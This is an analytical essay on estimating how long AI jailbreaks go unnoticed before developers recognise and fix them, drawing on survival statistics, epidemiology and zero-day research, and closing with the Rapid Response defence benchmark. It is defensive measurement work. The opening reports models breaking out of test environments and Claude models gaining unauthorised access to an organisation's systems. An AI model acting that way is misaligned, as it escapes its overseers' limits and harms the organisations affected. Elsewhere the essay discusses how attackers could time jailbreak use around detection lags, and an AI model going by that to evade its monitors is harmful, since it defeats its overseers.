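Anthropic's 2026 search of its own test records shows what can go wrong in such a search, although it was looking for break-ins by its models rather than for a jailbreak. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the search had found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

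The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later explained that the review had missed other transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, a research organisation preparing an independent investigation. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Better detection would not have helped the original review find it, because the review had not scanned those transcripts.

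Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search missed little, though four cases are a small test and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

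Searching stored logs later can also make up for a detector that was not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the flags, so reviewers received no alerts. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the stored conversations. Staff read 62 that the model had marked as high-risk and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

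Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5, a log search reaches back only 30 days from when staff stop the automatic deletion. If they stop it a week after recognising a jailbreak, the search reaches back only 23 days before they recognised it. The search also leaves out customers with zero retention.

Even if the oldest surviving use falls well within the 30 days, it may not be the first. Suppose people use a jailbreak about once a week, at random times. The chance that nobody uses it during a given three days is about 65%, so if the oldest surviving use is 27 days old, the three days without use before it are almost no evidence that it was the first. If the oldest surviving use is 2 days old, the 28 days without use before it are much better evidence, because a jailbreak used once a week would go unused for that long only about 2% of the time.

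### When the lag is longer than the logs

Suppose a developer keeps logs for 30 days and has searched them for the first use of each of ten jailbreaks. Seven had lags of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 27 days. People were already using the other three on the oldest day in the logs, so the developer records their lags as "30 or more". Statisticians call these three lags censored, meaning that only a minimum is known for each. The estimate depends heavily on how the developer treats them.

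| Treatment of the three censored lags | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | Mean of 11.0 days |
| Count each as exactly 30 days | Mean of 16.7 days |
| Assume a constant daily chance of recognition | Mean of 23.9 days |
| Use only the fact that they lasted at least 30 days | Median of 12 days |

Leaving out the three censored lags makes the mean much too low, because they are the longest. Counting them as 30 days each gives a total of 167 days, or 16.7 per jailbreak. This is still too low for the average lag, because each of the three lasted at least 30 days and perhaps far longer. But it is the correct average for the number of days a jailbreak went unnoticed during its first 30 days of use.

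The exponential estimate assumes that an unnoticed jailbreak has the same chance of being recognised every day, however long it has been in use. Counting only the first 30 days of each jailbreak's use, the developer recognised seven jailbreaks in a total of 167 days. The average lag is the reciprocal of that rate:

daily chance of recognition ≈ 7/167 ≈ 0.042

mean lag ≈ 167/7 ≈ 23.9 days

With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce this result from a true mean anywhere between about 12 and 60 days.

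The assumption of a constant chance matters even more than the small sample. It predicts that 28% of lags will exceed 30 days, close to the observed 30%, but the records contain no evidence of how long those lags lasted beyond 30 days. The three long cases may involve careful attackers who seldom used their jailbreaks, so monitors had little to find. If each had lasted 300 days, the true mean would be 97.7 days, and the surviving logs could look the same.

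The Kaplan–Meier method makes no assumption about how the chance of recognition changes over time. It starts with all ten jailbreaks unnoticed and works forward. At each lag on which a recognition occurred, it multiplies the share still unnoticed by the fraction of the remaining cases that were not recognised at that point:

share unnoticed after 12 days = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5

The median is therefore 12 days. All three censored jailbreaks lasted longer than that, so their exact durations don't affect it. Counting the cases would give the same answer here, but the method is more useful when some logs go back further than others. If one of the three had run on an account with only 10 days of logs, it would count as unnoticed for the first 10 days and then leave the calculation. Five cases would remain at day 12, and the share still unnoticed after that day would be 0.6 × 4/5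 = 0.48.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate stops at 30 days, with 30% of the jailbreaks still unnoticed. Calculating an average lag requires an assumption about when those jailbreaks would be noticed. A developer that reports only its median lag could be accurate and still leave out how long the slowest jailbreaks to be noticed were in use.

Both methods also assume that how long logs are kept is unrelated to how long a jailbreak lasts. This is reasonable if the developer keeps every conversation for 30 days, but doubtful if some customers choose shorter retention and attackers prefer to steal those customers' credentials. The jailbreaks that last longest would then have the shortest logs, and both methods would underestimate the lag.

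HIV researchers also face unknown starting dates, because doctors know when they diagnosed a patient but often not when the patient was infected. *Estimation of delay to diagnosis and incidence in HIV* assumes that infection happened between the patient's 16th birthday, or 1 January 1980, and the diagnosis. It narrows this range with biological markers that change as the infection progresses, and uses an exponential model to combine information from similar patients.

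A developer could set similar limits on the date a jailbreak was first used, between the release of the developer's first guarded model and the day it recognized the jailbreak. The number of accounts and variants in the surviving logs might serve as the marker of the jailbreak's age, because a technique that has spread widely has probably been around for some time. The developer would first have to measure how quickly jailbreaks spread, using cases with a known date of first use.

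### When the jailbreak is still undetected

The developer eventually recognised all ten invented jailbreaks. A jailbreak that the developer hasn't noticed yet isn't in the records, not even as "30 or more". Statisticians call this truncation, and it makes lags look shorter than they are.

*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates the problem with a COVID-19 example. Suppose researchers collect data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020 and measure the time from first symptoms to death. Someone who fell ill on 20 March is in the data only if they died within 16 days. For someone who fell ill on 31 March, the limit is 5 days. The data leave out people who died after 5 April, so the disease appears to kill faster than it does.

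The size of this bias is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a model has been available for 60 days, people begin using new jailbreaks at an even rate, and the lags follow an exponential distribution with a true mean of 60 days. The records can include a lag of *t* days only if first use happened during the model's first 60 − *t* days, which has a probability of (60 − *t*)/60. This is 90% for a lag of 6 days and 10% for a lag of 54 days.

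To find the share of jailbreaks recognised so far, multiply the frequency of each lag by this probability and add up the results. Writing *x* for *t*/60:

share recognised = ∫₀¹ *e*^(−*x*) (1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/*e* ≈ 37%

For the average lag in the records, weight each lag by the same amounts and divide by the share recognised:

average recorded lag = 60 × *e* × ∫₀¹ *x* *e*^(−*x*) (1 − *x*) d*x* = 60 × (3 − *e*) ≈ 17 days

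The developer's records would therefore show an average lag of 17 days when the true average is 60 days, even if every date in them were correct.

The bias shrinks as the model gets older. After a year under the same conditions, the developer would have recognised 84% of the jailbreaks, with an average lag of about 48 days. Its monitoring would appear almost three times slower than before, though it had not changed. A company that replaces its models every few months and restarts the count each time will always be in the early period, when the recorded lags are shortest.

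Truncation can also make detection seem to be getting faster. If a developer groups its jailbreaks by month of first use, the most recent month will tend to have the shortest average lag, because the records so far include only the ones it recognised quickly. Similarly, in the COVID-19 example, among people known to have died by 5 April, those who fell ill on 31 March died sooner after falling ill, on average, than those who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease had not changed.

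### Corrections from the study of diseases

Epidemiologists correct for truncation by taking into account how much time each case had to appear in the data. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies this idea to side effects of medicines, where a database holds only the reactions that have already happened. The simple approach is to look for the distribution of delays that makes the observed delays most probable. The corrected approach divides the probability of each delay by the probability that the delay would be short enough to observe:

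contribution of each case = *f*(*x*) / *F*(*t*)

For a jailbreak, *x* is the recorded lag and *t* is the time between first use and the date of the analysis. *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a lag of exactly *x*, and *F*(*t*) is the probability of a lag no longer than *t*. If the true mean is 60 days, a jailbreak first used 10 days ago has a 15% chance of being in the records, so each recorded one represents about 6.5 that started at the same time. The developer doesn't know the mean, so it tries different values and keeps the one that best fits all the cases.

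Another correction needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains that Lagakos and colleagues used it for AIDS caused by blood transfusions. Researchers knew when these patients had received the infected blood, but they could include only people who had already developed AIDS. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses data that the US Centers for Disease Control collected on patients who were all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could be included only if they developed AIDS within about two years.

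The method works backwards from the longest delay to the shortest, so statisticians call it reverse-time analysis. Take five invented jailbreaks that a developer has recognised so far:

| Jailbreak | Lag in days | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 45 |
| D | 20 | 50 |
| E | 40 | 55 |

Only C, D and E started long enough ago for a 40-day lag to be in the records. One of these three had a 40-day lag, so the method estimates that a third of lags are that long. Among the cases with lags of 20 days or less, C and D started long enough ago for a 20-day lag to appear. One of these two had a 20-day lag, so half of the remaining two-thirds, or another third, are 20 days long. The last third is divided equally among lags of 8, 5 and 3 days.

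In the raw records, three of the five lags are 8 days or less. The correction lowers the estimated share to one in three and raises the average from 15.2 to 21.8 days. A and B pulled the raw average down because they started so recently that they could be in the records only if their lags were short.

Neither correction can detect lags longer than the observation period. The oldest jailbreak in the table started 55 days ago, so every estimated share is a share of lags up to 55 days. If half of all jailbreaks went unnoticed for years, none of those would be in the records, and the calculation would give the same result. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* notes that truncated data always give delays beyond the cut-off a probability of zero, and that only data without the cut-off can correct this. The exponential model produces a figure for longer lags only by assuming that the pattern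 of the first 55 days continues.

Grouping cases by date of recognition causes a further error when the number of new jailbreaks rises or falls. If many people start attacking a newly released model, most jailbreaks in use will be recent, so those the developer recognises that week will tend to have short lags. When fewer new ones appear, older jailbreaks make up more of the total and the lags look longer. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) recommends grouping cases by starting date in most settings and correcting for truncation. It warns against also correcting for growth or decline early in an outbreak, because the two adjustments together can make the delay look too long.

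Once a developer has estimated the distribution of lags, it can also estimate how many jailbreaks it has yet to recognise. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* does this for a nerve disease that doctors often diagnose late, estimating how many patients a register is missing as a result. In the 60-day example, a developer that had recognised 40 jailbreaks, or 37% of the total, could expect about 69 more to be in use. But that figure includes long lags only because the example assumes an exponential distribution.

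### Estimating the number of unseen jailbreaks

A developer with two independent ways of finding jailbreaks can estimate how many it has missed, even if it doesn't know any of the lags. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample is marked, they infer that the first catch was about a tenth of the lake's fish.

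Suppose monitoring finds 40 jailbreaks and a bounty finds 25, with 10 found by both. Monitoring found 10 of the 25 in the bounty's sample, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all jailbreaks, there must be 100:

estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

found by either channel = 40 + 25 − 10 = 55

unseen = 100 − 55 = 45

Even if the method's assumptions hold, an overlap of 10 is so small that the true total could be anywhere from about 60 to 130.

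The most doubtful assumption is that the two channels find jailbreaks independently, because some jailbreaks are easy for both to find. Suppose there are 100 jailbreaks, half easy to find and half hard. Monitoring finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the bounty finds 40% and 10%. Monitoring still finds 40 in total and the bounty 25, but the overlap rises to about 14.5. The estimated total falls to 69, with about 18 unseen, when about 50 are actually unseen. The hard jailbreaks are the most likely to be missed, and they may also stay in use longest.

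A find in one channel can also lead to a find in the other. If staff add a bounty report to the monitoring system's training data and the system then flags the same jailbreak, the two finds are not independent, and counting them as an overlap makes the estimate too low. The developer should count an overlap only when monitoring flagged the jailbreak without using the report.

Differences in coverage have the opposite effect. A bounty for biology jailbreaks and a monitor for hacking will seldom find the same technique, so the overlap is small and the estimated total is too high. Fast repairs also reduce the overlap, because a bounty hunter can't demonstrate a jailbreak that the developer has already blocked. The developer can limit these errors by comparing channels only within one subject and over a short period. It also needs a fixed rule for when two variants count as the same jailbreak.

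A third channel, such as public posts, would help show whether two of the channels tend to detect the same jailbreaks, but it would not help with a technique that none of the three could detect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its threat intelligence staff had found no universal jailbreaks when they tried to get into private groups. It added that it could not easily tell whether there were none or it had failed to get into the right groups.

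Even if the estimated number of unseen jailbreaks is large, the developer may not need to make many separate fixes. According to the same report, many of the universal jailbreaks Anthropic knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also block others that nobody has found.

### Timing planted jailbreaks

A developer can avoid many of these problems by measuring the lag in a controlled test. Testers use a jailbreak that the monitoring staff do not know about, through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and record when they first succeed. The developer then measures how long the staff take to recognise it. The start date is certain, and tests that nobody notices stay in the data as censored lags, which the Kaplan–Meier method can handle. Anthropic's February report describes a partly similar test, in which the company regularly sends identical prompts to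 its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's cloud services to check whether the classifiers block the same content everywhere. That test does not measure how long staff take to notice a jailbreak that gets through. The results of controlled tests apply to real attacks only if the testers behave like real attackers, and a test lasting a few weeks cannot imitate someone who uses a jailbreak twice a year.

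### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders could make most of these estimates from a small table of cases, without seeing a prompt or a customer's name.

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| The rule for including cases and for counting variants | To tell whether the developer chose only some cases |
| The date of earliest confirmed use, or "at least" a number of days | To correct for deleted logs |
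| The dates of the signal and of recognition | To separate waiting for evidence from understanding it |
| The model's release date and the last date the table covers | To correct for jailbreaks not yet recognised |
| How far back each search went and what share of traffic it covered | To judge how likely it was to miss an earlier use |
| Every channel that found the jailbreak independently | To estimate how many jailbreaks remain unseen |

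Publishing even this much could help attackers. Someone who knows that a developer usually takes 40 days to notice a jailbreak has a better idea of how long to keep using one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details from the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's defences. The developer could reduce this risk by reporting lags in broad ranges and publishing them six months late. It could also give exact dates to an independent auditor who publishes only the estimates.

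No developer is known to publish such a table. None of the four axes in Anthropic's draft severity scale measures how long people used a jailbreak before the company noticed. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but not to publish dates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests with cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates measure how well the models resist the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test set, not how long a jailbreak would go unnoticed.

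Anthropic's February report comes closer, repeating an earlier estimate that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company said it was not aware of any such jailbreak in the previous six months or more. But even if accurate, a figure of one day in ten could mean one jailbreak that works for about 36 days of the year or 36 that each work for one day. The estimate also covers only jailbreaks that anyone can easily find online, so it excludes any period of private use before publication.

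Anthropic also reports that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned about privately, through its bounty and outside testers. It promised to discuss repair times again in its next risk report. Publishing those times would help outsiders estimate the exposure window, but they would still need the date of first use to know how long each jailbreak had worked before Anthropic heard of it.

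## What measurements of software flaws show

Makers of ordinary software also learn late about attacks on their products, and security researchers have been measuring the delay for years. They call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the maker knows about it, because the maker has then had zero days to fix it. Outsiders can seldom tell when a maker learned of a flaw, so studies often count a flaw as a zero-day if it was exploited before it became public. The code or file that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit.

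Attackers often start exploiting a flaw before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post for the security firm Mandiant, estimates that exploitation now begins an average of seven days before the patch.

### Searching old download records

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers use zero-days, with a method much like a look-back search for a jailbreak. They used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from customers who agreed to share them. They started with publicly known flaws in Windows software and looked up which malware exploited each one. Symantec's virus detections gave them digital fingerprints of the malicious files, which they searched for in a separate record of programs that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. If a file had reached any computer before the flaw became public, they counted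 the flaw as a zero-day and took the earliest download as the start of the attack.

The search worked because the download record covered all programs. A record of only suspicious files would have missed the early attacks, because nobody suspected the files used in them at the time.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as such. Attackers had used them for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a stated average of 312 days. The start and disclosure dates listed in the paper give an average of about 360 days, and the paper does not explain the difference.

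Both figures may be too low because the records begin in February 2008. Two of the attacks, including the longest, first appear in that month and may have started earlier. By the listed dates, attackers had used the ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 for an average of 213 days, and the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for an average of 544 days. Attackers may have become better at hiding, but the increase may also be due to the limited records, which could show at most about ten months of use for a flaw disclosed in December 2008.

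The choice of end date has the opposite effect. Bilge and Dumitras stopped counting when a flaw became public, and the software's maker may have known about it for some time by then. Earlier research they cite found that 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. Some of the 312 days may therefore be time spent fixing the flaw rather than time before the maker noticed it.

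Public sources would have given much worse estimates. Vulnerability databases listed an exploit release date for only four of the 18 flaws, and each date was within a day of the flaw's disclosure. Symantec's records showed that attackers had already been exploiting those four for 8 to 30 months. The date of a jailbreak's first public post could be just as misleading about when people began using it.

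Once the flaws were public, attacks on them became 2 to 100,000 times as frequent. Part of this increase may be because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and virus detections afterwards. But the number of different malicious files also rose at least 183-fold, and the researchers think attackers were copying exploits that had already worked.

The search also missed many zero-days. It found only seven of the 31 that, by the paper's count, Symantec's analysts had listed from the same years. Capture-recapture would put the total at 18 × 31 / 7, or about 80. This is probably too high, because the search could find only attacks that used an executable program, and many on the analysts' list used documents or web pages.

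### A private stock of exploits

In 2017 the RAND Corporation published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart of how long software flaws last when somebody keeps them secret. They had access to a collection of exploits from a private research group. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the group had developed 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, and Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the flaws had since become public.

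The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. If a flaw had the same chance of coming to light every year, an average of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The assumption of a constant chance therefore fits this collection fairly well, although somewhat more flaws came to light early than it predicts. The assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks.

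The Intercept (2017) reports that Ablon and Bogart found no pattern in how long different exploits lasted. Software makers fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones, and flaws in widely available programs no faster than flaws in obscure ones. Some exploits stopped working only because a software upgrade happened to remove the flaw, much as a routine classifier update can block a jailbreak the developer doesn't know about.

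Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. CyberScoop reports that others had discovered about 0.87% of the flaws in a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The rate for one interval can't simply be extrapolated to another, since a constant 5.7% a year would give 56% after 14 years rather than 40%.

The true rates are probably higher, because Ablon and Bogart could see only discoveries that became public. If a criminal group or an intelligence agency found one of the flaws and kept it secret, the study would still count it as unknown to others. The collection also came from a single group of professionals, who may have favoured flaws they expected to last.

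Publicly listed flaws seem to have shorter lives, probably in part because a public list leaves out every flaw that is still secret. Another RAND report gives average life spans of 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years, for flaws in two categories of infrastructure software, longer than the averages for other categories.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Google's Mandiant investigates computer break-ins and publishes a yearly report that includes dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a company's systems before anyone detects the intrusion. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but far below the 416 days of 2011.

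| Who first noticed the break-in | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 25 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

When a company notices a break-in after a few days, outsiders can no longer be the first to report it, so the break-ins they do report include many that the company had already missed. The longer median for outside warnings therefore doesn't mean that outsiders are slow to pass them on. A developer should expect the same pattern if it compares jailbreaks found by its monitors with those reported by researchers.

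Dwell times can be short even when detection is poor. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, so its attacks end quickly even at a company with no monitoring. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and the median dwell time in espionage cases was 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities.

About 38% of the 2025 break-ins that Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for more than 30 days, and about 12% for more than six months. These percentages exclude break-ins that nobody ever noticed.

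### What each study timed

None of the three studies measured quite the same thing as a jailbreak's discovery lag, which partly explains why their results range from two weeks to seven years.

| Study | Timed from | Timed to | Nearest equivalent for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | First recorded download of a malicious file | Public disclosure of the flaw | First use to first public post |
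| Ablon and Bogart | A private group has an exploit | The flaw becomes public or stops working | How long a finder can keep it secret and working |
| Mandiant | The intruder enters a company's systems | Someone detects the intruder | One attacker's first use to the first alert |

Bilge and Dumitras come closest to measuring the software equivalent of how long a jailbreak goes unnoticed, because they followed flaws from their first known use. Mandiant followed intruders, and a company may discover an intruder in nine days without learning of the flaw that let them in, just as a developer may ban a user without understanding the jailbreak.

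### Why jailbreaks may be easier to notice

A software maker usually can't see what happens on its customers' computers, so Bilge and Dumitras needed an antivirus company's records. A developer that hosts its own model may have a complete record of a jailbreak's use from the first time, and can tell from the model's answer whether the jailbreak worked, whereas a download record shows only that a malicious file arrived.

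Bilge and Dumitras had four years of downloads to search, but developers keep their records for much less time. With records from only the 30 days before each disclosure, they could have dated the start of just one of the 18 attacks. Companies investigating break-ins have the same problem. Kutscher writes that intruders using Brickstorm, a tool for keeping secret access to a network, stay for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep logs for 90. By the time such a company finds the intruder, it can no longer tell how the break-in began.

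A software patch protects only the people who install it, so attackers can keep exploiting unpatched computers long after the fix is released. When Bilge and Dumitras finished their study, 58% of the virus signatures linked to the 18 zero-days were still detecting attacks. When a developer updates a classifier on its own servers, the new protection immediately applies to every conversation that passes through it, so hosted models avoid most of this long period of exploitation. Models that people can download are still exposed to it because people can keep running the old version.

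Far more people can look for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing, while finding a flaw in a well-tested program takes specialist skill. Turning such a flaw into an exploit takes 22 days on average, according to SiliconANGLE. Others should therefore rediscover an easy jailbreak much sooner than you would expect from the RAND rates, though the time to rediscover a technique that takes an expert weeks to develop may be closer to that for an ordinary exploit.

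### Why they may be harder

Attackers can vary a jailbreak more easily than most exploits. Software attackers vary theirs too. Malware that changes its own files was one of the main reasons Bilge and Dumitras missed known zero-days, because each altered file has a new fingerprint. But those files still have to exploit the same faulty code. A reworded jailbreak may share no text with the original, and there may be no single fault behind both that an engineer could identify.

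This also makes it hard to date when a jailbreak stops working. A good software patch removes the flaw, so every exploit that depends on it stops working. Patches can fail, and Bilge and Dumitras cite research suggesting that over 10% of security patches contain bugs, but the maker can at least test whether the faulty code is gone. A new classifier usually blocks the known technique but leaves in place the tendency in the model that the technique exploited.

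A jailbreak also leaves no file on a victim's computer. Symantec could search for malicious files years later because copies had reached computers it monitored. Normally only the user and the developer can see a jailbreak's prompt, and the harmful output may be a page of instructions that the user copies out by hand. Once the developer has deleted the conversation, an outside researcher usually has nothing to search.

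### What carries over to jailbreaks

The methods used to measure software flaws are the part of this research that applies best to jailbreaks. A developer could repeat Bilge and Dumitras's work on its own conversations if it kept them long enough, including those no detector had flagged.

A developer could also adapt the RAND study using jailbreaks that its commissioned testers find. It would fix each one as usual, then count how many of these jailbreaks outsiders later try or report. Even a blocked attempt would show that someone else had found the technique. Unlike Ablon and Bogart, the developer would see private discoveries as well as public ones, provided the finders tried them on its model. No one has published such a figure for jailbreaks.

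A developer could easily copy Mandiant's split by who noticed first, giving separate medians for jailbreaks found by its monitors, reported by outsiders, and announced by the people using them.

Some findings about software flaws are reasonable as rough expectations for jailbreaks. Attackers who try to stay hidden will probably go unnoticed for several times as long as those who don't, and some cases will probably last very long even if the median is low. Attackers may also use a jailbreak more heavily when they expect to lose it. The 2011 break-in at the security company RSA exploited a flaw that had no patch yet. In the two weeks before the flaw became public, attackers sent the same exploit to 15 organisations, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. If jailbreak users behave this way, most of the traffic will come near the end, and a search that finds only the busy period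 will date the first use too late.

Publishing a jailbreak will probably increase its use, as publication did for software flaws, but the size of that increase can't be estimated from the software measurements. Attackers could keep exploiting a published flaw for years on computers whose owners had not installed the patch, whereas the developer of a hosted model can block the published version of a jailbreak for everyone.

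These durations do not apply to jailbreaks. The 312-day figure comes from Windows malware between 2008 and 2011, and Mandiant's 14-day figure depends partly on how often criminals send ransom notes. No ChatGPT jailbreak can have lasted 6.9 years, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate also cannot be used to estimate how many other people already have a jailbreak when a researcher reports it, because that rate comes from a stock of exploits that specialists built for software few people know how to attack.

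## Why fast patching depends on early discovery

A developer may need only two days to block a jailbreak it has recognised, but people may have been using it for a month before that. They can do harm with the jailbreak throughout its exposure window, and the fix time is only the last part of that window. Work on a fix can't start until the developer recognises the jailbreak, so faster repairs don't reduce the harm done during the discovery lag. Fast patching therefore prevents most of the harm only if discovery is also quick.

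Two of these premises are slightly too simple. Harm can continue after the fix, because users keep the malware or instructions they already have. A routine update may happen to block an unnoticed jailbreak, but a developer can't count on that. Neither exception makes the discovery lag less important.

### Counting the uses

If every use of a jailbreak does about the same harm, the total harm is proportional to the number of uses before the fix:

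harm = *u*(1) + *u*(2) + … + *u*(*L* + *F*)

Here *u*(*t*) is the number of uses on day *t*, *L* is the discovery lag in days and *F* is the fix time in days. If the number of uses is a constant *u* per day, the sum is *u* × (*L* + *F*).

Suppose attackers use a jailbreak once a day, and the developer takes 30 days to recognise it and 2 days to fix it. The attackers can then use it 32 times before the fix. Halving the fix time would reduce this to 31 uses, or 3% fewer, and even an instant fix would leave 30. If the developer instead recognised the jailbreak in 15 days, there would be 17 uses, or 47% fewer.

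Noticing the jailbreak a day sooner prevents one use, and so does fixing it a day faster. The lag before discovery matters more than the fix time only because it is longer. If cutting a day from testing costs less than noticing jailbreaks a day sooner, the developer should do that first, but the fix takes only two days, so it can save at most two days this way.

### When a public post brings a surge

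The use rate is seldom constant, and the best objection to the argument comes from cases where it jumps. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak privately once a day for 30 days and then posts it online. The post alerts the developer, but it also brings 1,000 uses a day for the two days the fix takes. Of the 2,030 total uses, 2,000 happen during the fix time, and halving that time prevents 1,000 of them.

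Surges like this are plausible. Attacks on software flaws rose sharply once the flaws became public, and votes on the JailbreakChat website suggest that interest in jailbreaks also concentrates on a few at a time. When Piet and colleagues used those votes to simulate daily use in 2023, particular prompts came to dominate the samples. But votes measure popularity rather than use, so the figure of 1,000 a day is only an illustration.

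Earlier discovery could have prevented the whole surge. If the developer had recognised the jailbreak on day 15, it would have patched the flaw on day 17, after 17 uses, and the post on day 30 would have described a technique that no longer worked.

| Change | Uses at a constant rate | Uses with a post on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2,030 |
| Fix time halved to 1 day | 31 | 1,030 |
| Discovery lag halved to 15 days | 17 | 17 |

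The developer could get most of this benefit by recognising the jailbreak less than 15 days sooner. If it did so on day 28, the fix would be ready when the post appeared. Recognising it on day 29 would leave one day of heavy use, the same result as halving the fix time.

How the developer finds out matters here. If the lag is shorter only because the author posts the jailbreak on day 15, the surge comes earlier and the total is still 2,015. The developer has to learn of the jailbreak in some other way, such as from its own monitoring or a confidential report, and it can't count on either. If the developer has a probability *q* of recognising the jailbreak by day 15 and otherwise learns of it from the post, then:

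average uses = 17*q* + 2,030(1 − *q*)

When *q* is about 0.5, this equals the 1,030 uses that remain after halving the fix time. In this example, a developer with a one in ten chance of catching a private jailbreak through monitoring would therefore do better to work on faster repairs. The reply also depends on the fix holding. If the post's readers can reword the technique until it works again, some of the surge will happen anyway.

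### Weighting uses by harm

Counting uses treats a curious teenager's experiment as equal to a criminal's attack on a hospital. Giving each use a weight *h* for the harm it does makes the formula more realistic:

harm = *h*(1) × *u*(1) + *h*(2) × *u*(2) + … + *h*(*L* + *F*) × *u*(*L* + *F*)

Weighting uses by harm can change which improvement is worth more. If the public post instead describes a variant that the earlier fix doesn't block, the surge of 2,000 uses happens whether or not the developer noticed the original jailbreak early. Recognising the original on day 15 instead of day 30 then prevents only 13 private uses, while halving the fix time prevents 1,000 public ones. Faster repair therefore prevents more harm unless the average private use does more than about 77 times as much harm as the average public one (1,000/13 ≈ 77).

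A ratio of that size is possible. Many people who try a jailbreak from a popular post only want to see whether it works, whereas someone who has kept a jailbreak secret for a month may be using it to break into companies. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate the ratio for a real case.

The draft severity scales could supply rough weights. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the Frontier Model Forum's draft scores severity (capability gain and scope) separately from likelihood (ease of deployment and discovery). The severity score could help set *h*, and the likelihood score gives some idea of how fast *u* will grow. Anthropic combines everything into one total, so a very harmful technique that few people can use can score the same as a milder one that anyone can copy. A developer deciding between faster discovery and faster repair would want the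 two scores separately.

The weight should also reflect what attackers could do without the jailbreak. If they can get the same help from another company's model, blocking the jailbreak prevents little harm, even if the developer acts early. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach.

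### The origin of rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed fast repair as an alternative to building a model that nobody can jailbreak. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. Under their proposal, a developer would watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of a class, block the whole class.

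To test the idea, the team built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six published jailbreak strategies. Some repeatedly rewrite a single prompt, while others build up to the harmful request over several turns. For each strategy, the team prepared three sets of attacks: one that the defence could learn from, a test set of the same kind, and a test set of altered versions that imitated attackers adapting to the defence. Each set used 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

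The defences don't learn from the observed examples alone. A language model first summarises how an example works and then writes similar attacks for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this step jailbreak proliferation. They combined it with five defences:

- Regex: a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and a filter blocks any prompt containing them.
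- Guard fine-tuning: the developer retrains the input classifier on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- Embedding: software converts prompts to lists of numbers, and a simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
- Guard few-shot: the input classifier sees the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt.
- Defense prompt: a language model writes text that the system adds to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack.

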